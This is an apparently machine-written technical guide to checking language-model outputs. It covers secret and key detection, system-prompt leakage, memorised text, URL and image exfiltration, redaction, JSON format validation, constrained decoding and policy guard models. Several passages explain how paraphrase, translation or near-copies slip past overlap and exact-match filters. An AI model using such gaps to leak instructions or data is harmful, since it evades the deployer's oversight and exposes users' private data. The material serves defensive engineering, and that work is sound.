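The score ignores the order of the characters, so the start of the alphabet looks as random as a real key. No string of 11 characters or fewer can reach 3.5, so the test never flags a password that short, however random it is.

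Patterns and entropy both produce many false alarms, so some systems add a second step to filter them out. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), pattern matching flagged possible keys in 1,380 conversations with language models. A classifier trained to tell real keys from placeholders such as "insert_your_key" kept 84 of these conversations, which contained 34 different keys. If the classifier was right, about 94% of the flagged conversations were false alarms. These keys were in users' prompts, but models also produce many placeholders when they write sample code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model for the second step.

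Privacy Filter also looks for secrets. On CredData, a collection of program code with labelled credentials, its recall measured by token is 96.5% and its precision is 75.0%, so one flagged token in four isn't part of a secret. When a match has to cover exactly the right characters, F1 falls from 84.4 to 62.4, so the filter may leave part of a key visible or remove some of the code around it.

Some strings that look like keys aren't secret. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which measures scanners against 194 verified credentials, leaves out Microsoft Azure identifiers that are public by design.

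Deployers can avoid most of this guesswork for their own keys, because they know them. The software compares each response with a list of the keys and blocks any exact match. The list can store a hash of each key (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the original) instead of the key itself, so that someone who steals the list doesn't get the keys. The software then compares those hashes with the hashes of strings in the response. Exact matching almost never raises a false alarm on a long key, but it can't find a key that isn't on the list, such as one in a file that a user uploaded.

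*PRISM* (2026) checks for secrets while the model is still generating. Its signals include credential patterns, runs of eight or more digits, overlap with source material, and how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When a model copies a key, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one token at each step, even though the key itself looks random.

### Hidden instructions

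Deployers give a model instructions that users don't normally see, covering rules, tone and sometimes business information. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts it as leakage if responses let someone reconstruct the protected parts of these instructions without authorization, whether verbatim, nearly verbatim or only in meaning.

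The usual output filter looks for overlap between the response and the instructions. One measure, which PRISM also uses, is the share of three-token sequences in the response that occur in the source. Suppose the shop's instructions include "Never refund more than 50 euros without a human", and the assistant writes "I can never refund more than 50 euros myself". If we count words instead of tokens, the response has seven three-word sequences, and four of them appear in the instruction, so the overlap is 57%. If the assistant writes "Larger refunds need a colleague's approval", the overlap is zero, although the customer still learns most of the rule.

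Comparing meanings can catch the second version. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses a model to turn the response and the instructions into lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The framework sets its threshold to miss as few leaks as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. False alarms could be common because an assistant's answers cover the same topics as its instructions. For example, a customer who asks about the refund limit may be entitled to hear it. The deployer therefore has to decide which instructions are secret before a similarity score can be useful.

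Nayan and colleagues also describe PromptKeeper, a defence that checks a response's probabilities for signs of leakage. If it flags the response, the model generates a new one with dummy instructions in place of the real ones. The new response can't disclose the protected text, but it may be less useful because the model no longer has the deployer's rules.

### Memorised text

Models can reproduce passages from their training data. Some of these contain private information, and others are public but under copyright or a licence. Public code fits the definition of a leak only loosely, because anyone can read it, but the recipient may have to meet the licence's conditions to use it.

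Since 2022, GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, has had a filter for suggestions that match public code. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the original option, which blocked matching suggestions of 150 characters or more, ignoring whitespace. Copilot now compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the settings, it discards a match or shows it with a link to the source and the licence. According to GitHub, fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. The index leaves out private code, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so the filter can miss matches with very new code.

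A match doesn't prove copying either. GitHub demonstrates the feature by having users write FizzBuzz, a common beginner's exercise. Thousands of people have independently written nearly the same function, and the sample log lists two matching files, one under a restrictive licence and one with no licence that GitHub could identify.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter filter, built to test how much exact matching could achieve. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The software stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports one that isn't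 there. The researchers stored only sequences that appear more than once in the data, which reduced the table for an 800-gigabyte dataset to 1.6 gigabytes.

The model then produced near-copies, in which it changed punctuation, misspelled words or wrote "&" for "and", and continued the memorised passage. Copilot's filter had the same weakness at the time and let through well-known code with different variable names. Ippolito and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, counting near-copies doubled the number of memorised passages.

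Later work on other models has found a similar gap. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 2 32B, an open model, would continue Wikipedia passages from memory. The model could reproduce 1.42% of them exactly and 2.57% if small differences were allowed. Some passages that it would never have repeated exactly had a more than 85% chance of coming out as near-copies.

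Commercial safeguards don't reliably stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from August and September 2025 in which commercial models produced long, nearly exact passages of copyrighted books. Two of the models complied with a plain request.

### Paraphrase, translation and inference

Matching compares characters or words, so it can miss a leak that conveys the same information in different ones. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), 100 of 200 labelled outputs from agent systems disclosed sensitive content, and exact matching missed 12 of those 100. The share missed would vary with the task and would be higher for a model that summarises documents than for one that quotes them.

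Word-overlap checks miss almost all translated leaks, because a German version of an English instruction shares few words with it. They have similar trouble with re-encoded text. Comparing meanings helps catch translations if the comparison model handles both languages, but the deployer needs the original to compare with, so this method can't find personal data that the deployer has never listed.

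Leaks that depend on inference are harder to find. A response to Ben might mention "the customer next door to you who ordered the crutches". Ben knows who that is, even though the response contains no name, address or number. Yashwant and colleagues point out that a name, a job title and an employer are often enough to find a person. The details can also appear in separate responses over many turns.

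Privacy Filter does poorly even on a simple form of inference. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote texts that define a code word, such as "marigold" for an electricity account number, and much later give the number next to the code word. The further the number was from the definition, the more often the filter missed it. A language model given the full conversation might do better, but it will lack some of what Ben knows about his neighbours.

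### Links and images

A response can leak data to a third party even if the user is entitled to everything in it. A web address can contain data after the domain name, and whoever runs the server receives the whole address when somebody opens it. The user has to click a link to open it, but the chat window may request an image's address, and so send the data, as soon as it displays the response.

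SecretSifter searches web addresses for credentials, but searching them for private data helps only if the data is recognizable. Checking the destination is safer. The software compares each address with a list of approved domains and removes any others or shows them as plain text. The chat window can also block images from domains that aren't on the list. For the shop, the list might contain its own site and the delivery company's. This restriction causes the shop few problems, but it would make a research assistant that has to cite the open web much less useful.

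Slack presents its URL filtering as protection against phishing, the luring of people to fraudulent pages. Phishing is a separate danger from leaking data through a URL, and a filter that blocks only known phishing sites may do nothing to stop such leaks. In either case, the filter has to run before the response appears on screen.

### Masking, placeholders and withholding

When the software finds a leak, it can mask the text, replace it with a placeholder or withhold the whole response. For example, it could use any of these methods if it flagged the names in the response "Anna Keller asked Tom Brandt to collect her parcel. Tom Brandt will pay."

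| Method | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Masking | [REDACTED] asked [REDACTED] to collect her parcel. [REDACTED] will pay. |
| Consistent placeholders | [PERSON_1] asked [PERSON_2] to collect her parcel. [PERSON_2] will pay. |
| Withholding | This response is not available. |

Masking and consistent placeholders both keep the rest of the text. Masking reveals less, but the reader can no longer tell who is paying. Consistent placeholders preserve that information, which is especially useful when another program or model has to work with the text. They also preserve the links between facts, so anyone who identifies PERSON_2 learns everything the response contains about that person.

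Using the same placeholder for every mention of a person is difficult in practice. In the system that Yashwant and colleagues built, "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" get the same placeholder, but "Andre" alone gets a different one, so a reader can mistake one person for two. Databricks' built-in template uses labels such as [NAME] and [EMAIL], which show the type of data but don't distinguish between people.

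Databricks has a language model rewrite the text to insert these labels, so the model could change something else by mistake. Software that replaces only the characters a detector has marked doesn't have this problem.

Withholding the whole response protects against leaks that the detector found only in part, such as a key with half its characters marked. It is also the most disruptive option, because one phone number can deprive the user of a long and otherwise correct answer. That loss is usually justified to protect a password or a private key, but rarely to protect a colleague's name in a meeting summary.

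### What redaction comes too late for

By the time an output check runs, the model has already read the data. If an outside company runs the model, that company has received it too. Yashwant and colleagues list the other places where copies end up, including application logs and the traces that developers keep for debugging. For these reasons, they redact the data before sending it to the model.

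When a Databricks guardrail blocks a response, the customer gets an error message, but if the deployer has turned on logging of requests and responses, the original text is still saved unredacted in the log table. Every employee with access to the table can read it. Deployers need to restrict access to such logs or redact them separately.

Redacting before the call isn't always possible, because the shop assistant needs an order's details to answer questions about it. But the shop can limit which records the assistant may fetch. If the lookup tool had returned only the logged-in customer's orders, Anna's address would never have reached the model.

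Redaction also can't undo what the assistant has already done with a tool. The assistant told Ben that it had "sent a copy to anna.k@example.com". If that is true, removing the address from the message doesn't recall the email, and Anna may now have details of Ben's refund.

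## What format validation guarantees

Redaction can break a response that a program has to read. If the leak check replaces "A-1093" with "[REDACTED]", the response to Ben no longer contains an order number, and the shop's software may reject it. Format validation checks for such problems by testing whether a response has the structure the receiving program expects. Unlike moderation, which has to judge meaning, a format validator applies exact rules, so it gives the same result every time it checks the same response. Those rules test structure, so a valid response can still have incorrect content.

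### Four levels of validity

For the shop assistant's response to Ben, "valid" could mean four different things.

| Level | Question | Response to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does it parse as JSON? | yes |
| Schema | Does it have the required fields, with values of the right type and form? | yes |
| Records | Do the values agree with what the shop knows? | no |
| Use | Can the receiving program safely display, store or run the text? | depends on the program |

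A parser turns text into fields and values. The response to Ben parses, but it wouldn't if the assistant had added a comma after the last field or written "Here is your answer:" before the opening brace.

For the schema level, suppose the shop uses this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["reply", "refund_eur", "order_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "reply": {"type": "string"},
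    "refund_eur": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$"}
  }
}
```

The response passes validation because it has exactly the three required fields, the refund of 40 is a non-negative number, and "A-1093" is an A followed by a hyphen and four digits. A refund of "forty" would fail because it is text, not a number.

The response fails when checked against the records. Anna's and Ben's order numbers both match the pattern, so finding the error takes the same account lookup as finding the leak. That lookup can also show whether the customer paid at least 40 euros for the order. It is also useful to check whether the amount in the message matches `refund_eur`. This check needs no records, but this schema can't express it because it describes each field separately.

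### Text that a program displays or runs

A JSON string can hold any text, so `reply` can fit the schema and still contain text that a browser or database treats as instructions. If the shop inserts the reply directly into a web page, the browser will interpret anything in angle brackets as formatting or code. If the shop saves the chat by pasting the reply into a database query between single quotation marks, the apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends the quotation early, and the database treats the rest of the message as part of the query. Usually this only causes an error, but a reply written to exploit it could change or expose data.

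OWASP, a software security foundation, calls this "improper output handling" and lists it among the main risks of applications built on language models. The remedies are older than language models. For a web page, the program escapes the text by replacing characters that have a special function. For example, it replaces "<" with "&lt;" so that the browser displays the sign instead of treating it as code. For a database, the program sends the text separately from the query, so that an apostrophe in the text isn't treated as part of the query. Programs that run commands can choose from a fixed list instead of running text from the model.

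Replies should be escaped at the point of use because each destination has its own special characters. If an output check escaped every reply for the web, a shop's database would store the name of a customer named O'Brien as "O&#39;Brien", and his parcel label might show the same characters. Web escaping also wouldn't protect a spreadsheet, which may treat a cell beginning with "=" as a formula. JSON's own escaping gives no protection after parsing, because the parser removes it.

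The lack of code in the reply to Ben isn't a good reason to trust the program that displays it. The program can handle any reply if it escapes text properly, but otherwise it is safe only until a reply contains characters that need escaping.

### Validate and retry

A deployer can get responses that fit a schema by testing each finished response and asking again if it fails. Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied a typical version of this loop:

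1. The prompt includes the schema and asks for JSON only.
2. The software validates the response with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data.
3. If validation fails, the software sends the model the error message and asks again, up to three times.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 3,997 attempts. Each run took a question through three stages, each with its own schema. Of all attempts, 28.2% failed, but 948 of 973 runs eventually completed all three stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to models in general. Without Haiku, the rate was 9.3%, and the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 failed between 3.5% and 5.3% of the time.

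The most common failure, with 681 cases, was JSON wrapped in a code fence, the row of backticks that chat programs use to mark code. Software can easily remove a fence, but only 48.0% of these responses passed once it was gone. Most of the others also exceeded a length limit.

When a response is wrapped in a Markdown code fence and also exceeds a length limit, the parser stops at the fence and the error message reports only invalid JSON. The model has to remove the fence before it gets any feedback about length. Haiku 4.5 ran out of attempts in 24 runs. In all 24, the first and last attempts both broke the same length limit, and in 23 the model had received the length error once before its final attempt. Amit Verma recommends removing the fence before validation so that the first error message reports the length violation, but hasn't tested whether models then correct it.

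Sometimes a response fails validation because the schema is too strict. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were texts somewhat over the length limit, such as 417 characters where the schema allowed 400. When Amit Verma tested the same stored responses against higher limits, all 18 length failures passed. In another case, a GPT-5.6 model returned the identifier "888_7th_avenue" for something whose name was a street address. The identifier matched the name but was invalid because the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter. Deployers can avoid some length failures by measuring how long responses usually are before setting a limit.

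Retries also add delay and expense. Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with three if every attempt had passed. As with any check, each retry gives a wrong value another chance to pass.

Validating afterwards lets the software test any rule a programmer can code. For example, one of the study's checks compared a stated number of facts with the number listed, which JSON Schema can't do.

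### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of catching them. Like the filter that Ippolito and colleagues built against memorised text, it blocks tokens while the model is generating:

1. Before generation starts, it compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.
2. At each step, it looks up which tokens the current state permits.
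3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they add up to one.
5. It samples a token from them and moves to the next state.

In the automaton for the shop's order numbers, one state permits only "A", the next only a hyphen, and the next four only digits. A token can contain several characters, so "109" moves the automaton three states ahead. JSON allows objects to be nested to any depth, and a fixed number of states can't track how many braces are open. Software that handles nested JSON therefore uses a grammar with a stack, which lists the parts still to be closed.

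In symbols, the new probability of a permitted token is

p′(token) = p(token) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose the assistant has written everything up to `"refund_eur":` and the schema requires a number of at least zero. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.50 | no | 0 |
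| `40` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `€` | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| `4` | 0.06 | yes | 0.15 |
| `0` | 0.04 | yes | 0.10 |

Z is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the probability of "40" becomes 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Without the mask, the model would most likely have opened a quotation mark and written the amount as text, which the shop's software would reject. The mask prevents this, but it allows refunds of 0 and 4 euros as well as 40.

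Compilation can be slow, depending on the software. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) compared two libraries on 14 schemas. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema, while Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model, and took up to 19.5 seconds. Outlines also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of five models, while XGrammar had little effect. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a way to prepare masks in advance, even for programming languages such as Java and Go, and generate almost as fast as without constraints.

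A deployer can build some checks against its records into the schema. The shop knows which orders are Ben's, so the schema for his chat can limit `order_id` to those orders, say A-2210 and A-2217. The assistant then can't write A-1093, which is Anna's order. But if it has fetched Anna's record by mistake, the schema forces it to put one of Ben's order numbers on a refund meant for her order. A lookup that checks whether the order is Ben's would have caught A-1093, but it will accept A-2210. Permitting a value such as "unknown" gives the model an alternative but doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

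### What interrupts the guarantee

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid response only if the software supports the whole schema and the model reaches the end.

Providers support different parts of JSON Schema, and some reject large or deeply nested schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, using five schemas. Each model did every extraction once with the schema in the prompt and once with its provider's structured output mode, which relies on constrained decoding. Structured mode lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. Much of the drop came from a 31-field CV schema, which all three providers rejected in structured mode. With that schema in the prompt, 26 of 42 attempts produced valid output.

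The effect varied. In structured mode, GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers, which contain long lists of citations, rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the constraints compete with the model's attention to the document, but didn't test this. A deployer can easily check whether a provider accepts a schema, but has to run the real task to find out whether the constraint helps.

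Truncation breaks the guarantee because masking ensures only that the text so far could still become valid. If the model reaches its token limit at `{"reply": "Sorry about that. I have`, every token so far was permitted, but the result isn't JSON. A low limit can truncate many responses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) reports a test on maths problems, without a schema, in which one model limited to 256 new tokens ran out on 59.2% of the problems. With its reasoning mode on, the same model spent all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer. The receiving program should therefore check why generation stopped before parsing the response.

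A model may also refuse the request. An interface can report the refusal separately from the structured response, but the deployer's software then has to handle a result that doesn't fit the schema. If the schema applies even to refusals, the model still has to fill every field. The shop's assistant could put an apology in `reply` and 0 in `refund_eur`, but `order_id` would need an order number even if no order was involved. A program that reads only `refund_eur` and `order_id` would then receive a refund of €0 for an order the model may have made up.

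### Valid structure with wrong values

In practice, responses that pass format validation often contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in their answers with a reference. The texts were Wikipedia passages, transcripts of scanned documents and meeting transcripts. Across all three, every model passed JSON validation more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

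Accuracy varied widely between sources. The best model got 83.0% of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. Even on the Wikipedia passages, no model got more than 52.6% of answers entirely right. In one of the meetings, the participants gave their target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error no schema would catch.

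Strict scoring causes some of these errors. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. A response that fails validation gets zero for all its values, so format failures also lower the value scores. Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could, which may have made the models less accurate. Their e-mail addresses share a name with one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, but that model came sixth, and the gap between format and content appears for all 21 models.

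In a small additional test, they passed the schema to the provider for enforcement on the 115 meeting transcripts.

| Model | Valid, schema in prompt | Valid, enforced | Values right, schema in prompt | Values right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

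Enforcement barely changed the accuracy of the values. The small gains for the Gemini models probably come from the scoring rule, since invalid responses score zero and enforcement made them less common. Dividing the value score by the share of valid responses gives about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash both with and without enforcement. None of the models reached 100% validity with enforcement, and GPT-5.4 got worse. The benchmark limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so truncation may be partly responsible.

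When a schema is long, a model's output can fail even format validation. One ExtractBench schema has 369 fields for the financial reports that American companies file with their regulator. Six models tried seven reports each, and none of the 42 outputs was valid in either mode. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the result may no longer hold.

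The zero also makes the models look worse than they were. With the schema in the prompt, 20 of the 42 attempts failed because of a stray comma before a closing brace, which strict parsers reject and more tolerant ones accept. Nobody knows how many of those 20 outputs would have fitted the schema if a tolerant parser had read them. In another 19 attempts, the model returned nothing.

The number of fields seems to contribute to these failures independently of output length, though a single large schema is weak evidence for a general rule. The research papers needed about as much output as the financial reports, some 25,000 tokens each, but their schema had only 16 fields, and 39% of the outputs were valid. A deployer whose schema has hundreds of fields could try splitting the task into several smaller requests.

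### Whether constrained decoding harms reasoning

Masking changes what a model writes, so it could also change the answer. Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers worse, partly because they compare different things.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the biggest losses in accuracy. Ray tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar fields. When the prompt asked for JSON but the software didn't enforce it, 61.5% of responses were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. When the software enforced a schema that allowed only the answer, all responses were valid, but only 11.0% of answers were right.

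The arithmetic problems suggest a reason. Without enforcement, the models answered 32.2% of them correctly, but only 3.3% both correctly and in valid JSON. Most correct answers therefore came in text the schema would have forbidden, probably because the models worked through each problem before answering. Enforcement left no room for this working, and accuracy was 5.3%.

Whether this counts as harm depends on whether a person or a program uses the answer. A person could read the right answer in a malformed response, but a program that accepts only valid JSON couldn't use it. For such a program, accuracy across all tasks fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The greater danger is that responses with a wrong answer in valid form rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, because a program can't detect a wrong answer the way it can detect broken JSON.

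A second test by Ray is harder to explain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but 91.5% were correct without it and only 48.0% with it. Nearly all the failures under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the decoder enforced the same rules that the validator tests, enforcement should have made almost no difference, because the model was already writing valid entries. Some other difference between the two modes probably matters, such as a field order or spacing that the decoder imposes and the validator ignores, or a fault in the serving software. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but reports that another model's accuracy changed when it ran on different software.

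Chavan tested five models of a similar size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that constrained decoding mostly helped. All five reached 100% validity, and the smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with XGrammar. The tasks were mainly data extraction, data generation and function calling, which require little reasoning. A typical failure was writing a price as the text "4.98" instead of a number, which masking corrects completely. There were only 14 tasks, though, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points of validity.

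The same study shows errors that masking can't correct. One task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and since the schema accepted a single call, enforcement changed nothing. Another model made both calls and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

#### The request or the mask

A drop in accuracy may come from asking for JSON rather than from enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by running the same prompt with and without masking, which enforces the format. On six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by 1.6. They found a significant effect in 39 of 72 comparisons across models, tasks and formats, and in 36 of those the effect was present without masking. Three newer commercial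 models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

Some effects are much larger than the average. On competition maths in JSON, an open model with 3 billion parameters lost 11.9 points without masking and 22.8 with it. Luv Verma reaches the opposite conclusion in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar also determines where a response ends, so a comparison between free text and a constrained answer may reflect how much room the model had to answer as well as the effect of masking.

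Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking doesn't do harm when everything else is equal. Their proof is short. At each step, masking divides the probability of a permitted token by Z, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

p′(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

with one Z for each of its n tokens. No Z is greater than one, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the model's reasoning before the answer is the same with and without the mask.

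This is compatible with an objection that Lee and colleagues describe. Masking checks only the next token, so it can permit a token after which every likely continuation is forbidden. Suppose the shop asks for an order's status and permits only "partly refunded" and "not refunded". The assistant begins with "partly" 60% of the time and would then usually continue with "shipped", but "partly shipped" isn't on the list.

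| Status | Without masking | With masking | Model's own odds among permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| partly shipped | 54% | 0% | – |
| partly refunded | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| not refunded | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| other | 4% | 0% | – |

If "not refunded" is correct, masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires. But masking also raises the probability of the wrong answer "partly refunded" from 6% to 60%, even though the model is six times as likely to produce "not refunded" without masking. The last column shows the distribution that an ideal constraint would produce. Calculating it exactly is impractical for real responses, so researchers have developed approximations.

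In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from schemas that restricted the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. Schemas that fixed only the format helped less. The schemas they tested had at most two fields, so the results may not carry over to more complicated ones.

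The four main studies differ in ways that account for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Size of models tested locally | Tasks | Room for working under the schema | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | 0.5 to 3 billion | arithmetic, logic, calendar entries | none in the main test | mostly worse, better for one model |
| Chavan | 0.6 to 4 billion | generating and extracting data, function calls | little needed | mostly better |
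| Lee and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion | maths, science, logic puzzles | inside the structured response | slightly worse on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1.7 to 32 billion | arithmetic, letter puzzles, competition maths | before the answer or in its own field | equal or better |

Ray asked models to join the last letters of several words, as did Nguyen and colleagues. Ray's models got at most 0.5% right in either mode, so the task couldn't show any effect of masking. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, six models got between 61% and 92% right when they reasoned in free text before giving a constrained JSON answer.

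The most consistent finding is that models do better when they can work out the answer before the format constraint applies. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a second call. In a small test with four models, Ray measured 26.8% accuracy when the schema had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before the software applied the format.

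A second call adds cost and delay. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method in which the model reasons freely and then switches to constrained JSON within one response, which added fewer than 15 tokens. The shop may not need either method for a response like the one to Ben, which needs little reasoning. If it uses one, its software has to hide the reasoning from the customer, because the model may copy details from the records into it.

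## How a response is checked against the deployer's own rules

Policy enforcement tests responses against the shop's own rules. A response can break one of these rules even if it is harmless, leaks nothing and fits its schema. The assistant might explain a customer's rights under consumer law, although the shop doesn't want it to give legal advice, or promise a refund that the refund policy excludes.

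Most deployers want to keep violence and help with crime out of their products, so one list of harm categories can serve many of them, but their own rules differ much more. Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, has 25 categories of violation, which include asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) note that content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for under-18s. General-purpose guard models perform poorly on such rules. On a test set built around Roblox's categories, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 3.5 and WildGuard 15.1.

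### What the check has to see

It helps to sort a deployer's rules by the evidence a check needs in order to apply them.

| Evidence | Example of a rule | What the check needs for the response to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The response alone | The assistant may refund at most 50 euros without human involvement. | the `refund_eur` field |
| The documents it draws on | Every statement about returns must follow from the shop's refund policy. | the refund policy |
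| The state of the world | The assistant may say it has made a refund only if the payment went through. | the payment records |
| Earlier turns | The assistant may make a refund only after offering a replacement. | the conversation so far |

If the 50-euro limit applies to each refund, the response to Ben respects it, because `refund_eur` is 40. Checking a limit on the whole conversation would require the earlier turns. The response alone doesn't show whether the rules about payments and replacements were followed, because the model could write "I have refunded 40 euros" whether or not the money has left the shop's account.

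A guard model usually returns a verdict even when it lacks the evidence for one, so the deployer may not notice that the verdict is a guess. Databricks, whose guardrails pass only one message to the judging model, advises deployers not to write rules that refer to anything outside that message.

### Rules in code

One line of code enforces the 50-euro limit by rejecting any response in which `refund_eur` is greater than 50. Comparing two numbers has a negligible error rate, so the only risk is a programming mistake.

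The shop could also set a maximum refund of 50 euros in its schema, but the effect depends on when the software enforces it. If the software validates finished responses, a refund of 80 euros fails and an employee can take over. If it uses constrained decoding, the assistant can't write 80, so it writes a permitted amount instead, perhaps 8, and no employee learns that it was going to refund more.

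Code does worse on the `reply` field, where the assistant can word the same promise in many ways. "I'll refund the other 80 euros on Friday" exceeds the limit even if `refund_eur` is 40. A pattern could match amounts near the word "refund", but it would miss "you'll get all your money back", which contains neither.

Word lists also flag too much. If the shop doesn't want the assistant to recommend competitors, it could search responses for their names, but this would block a harmless answer about whether a competitor's charger fits a phone Ben bought from the shop. Databricks' sample rule on competitors has an exception for incidental mentions, which a search for names can't apply.

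Error rates for rules on free text depend on how much the wording varies. Exact matching misses some leaks even when the software has the sensitive text to compare against. Promises have no fixed wording, so a pattern written to catch them would probably miss more.

### Guard models that read a written policy

Some guard models take the deployer's policy as input. The deployer writes the rules in ordinary language, and the software sends them to the guard with the response. The guard returns a verdict, sometimes with the numbers of the rules that the response broke. The deployer changes a rule by editing the text. Willner (2026), who co-founded a company that develops such a tool, contrasts this in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* with older classifiers, which needed weeks or months of relabelling and retraining after each policy change.

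OpenAI released a guard of this type, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which can help a deployer see why it flagged a response. But the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

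In OpenAI's own test, the guard had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a result counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger version got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these figures. A guard that was right 95% of the time on each of 15 independent policies would get all 15 right only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so per-policy accuracy can't be calculated from these results.

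OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading model when a deployer has too few examples to train a classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

#### Whole policies and single rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The guard had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The easiest policies had an average of 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest policies had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The table shows how often models got the whole list right.

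| Model | What it judged in one call | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | one rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | one rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
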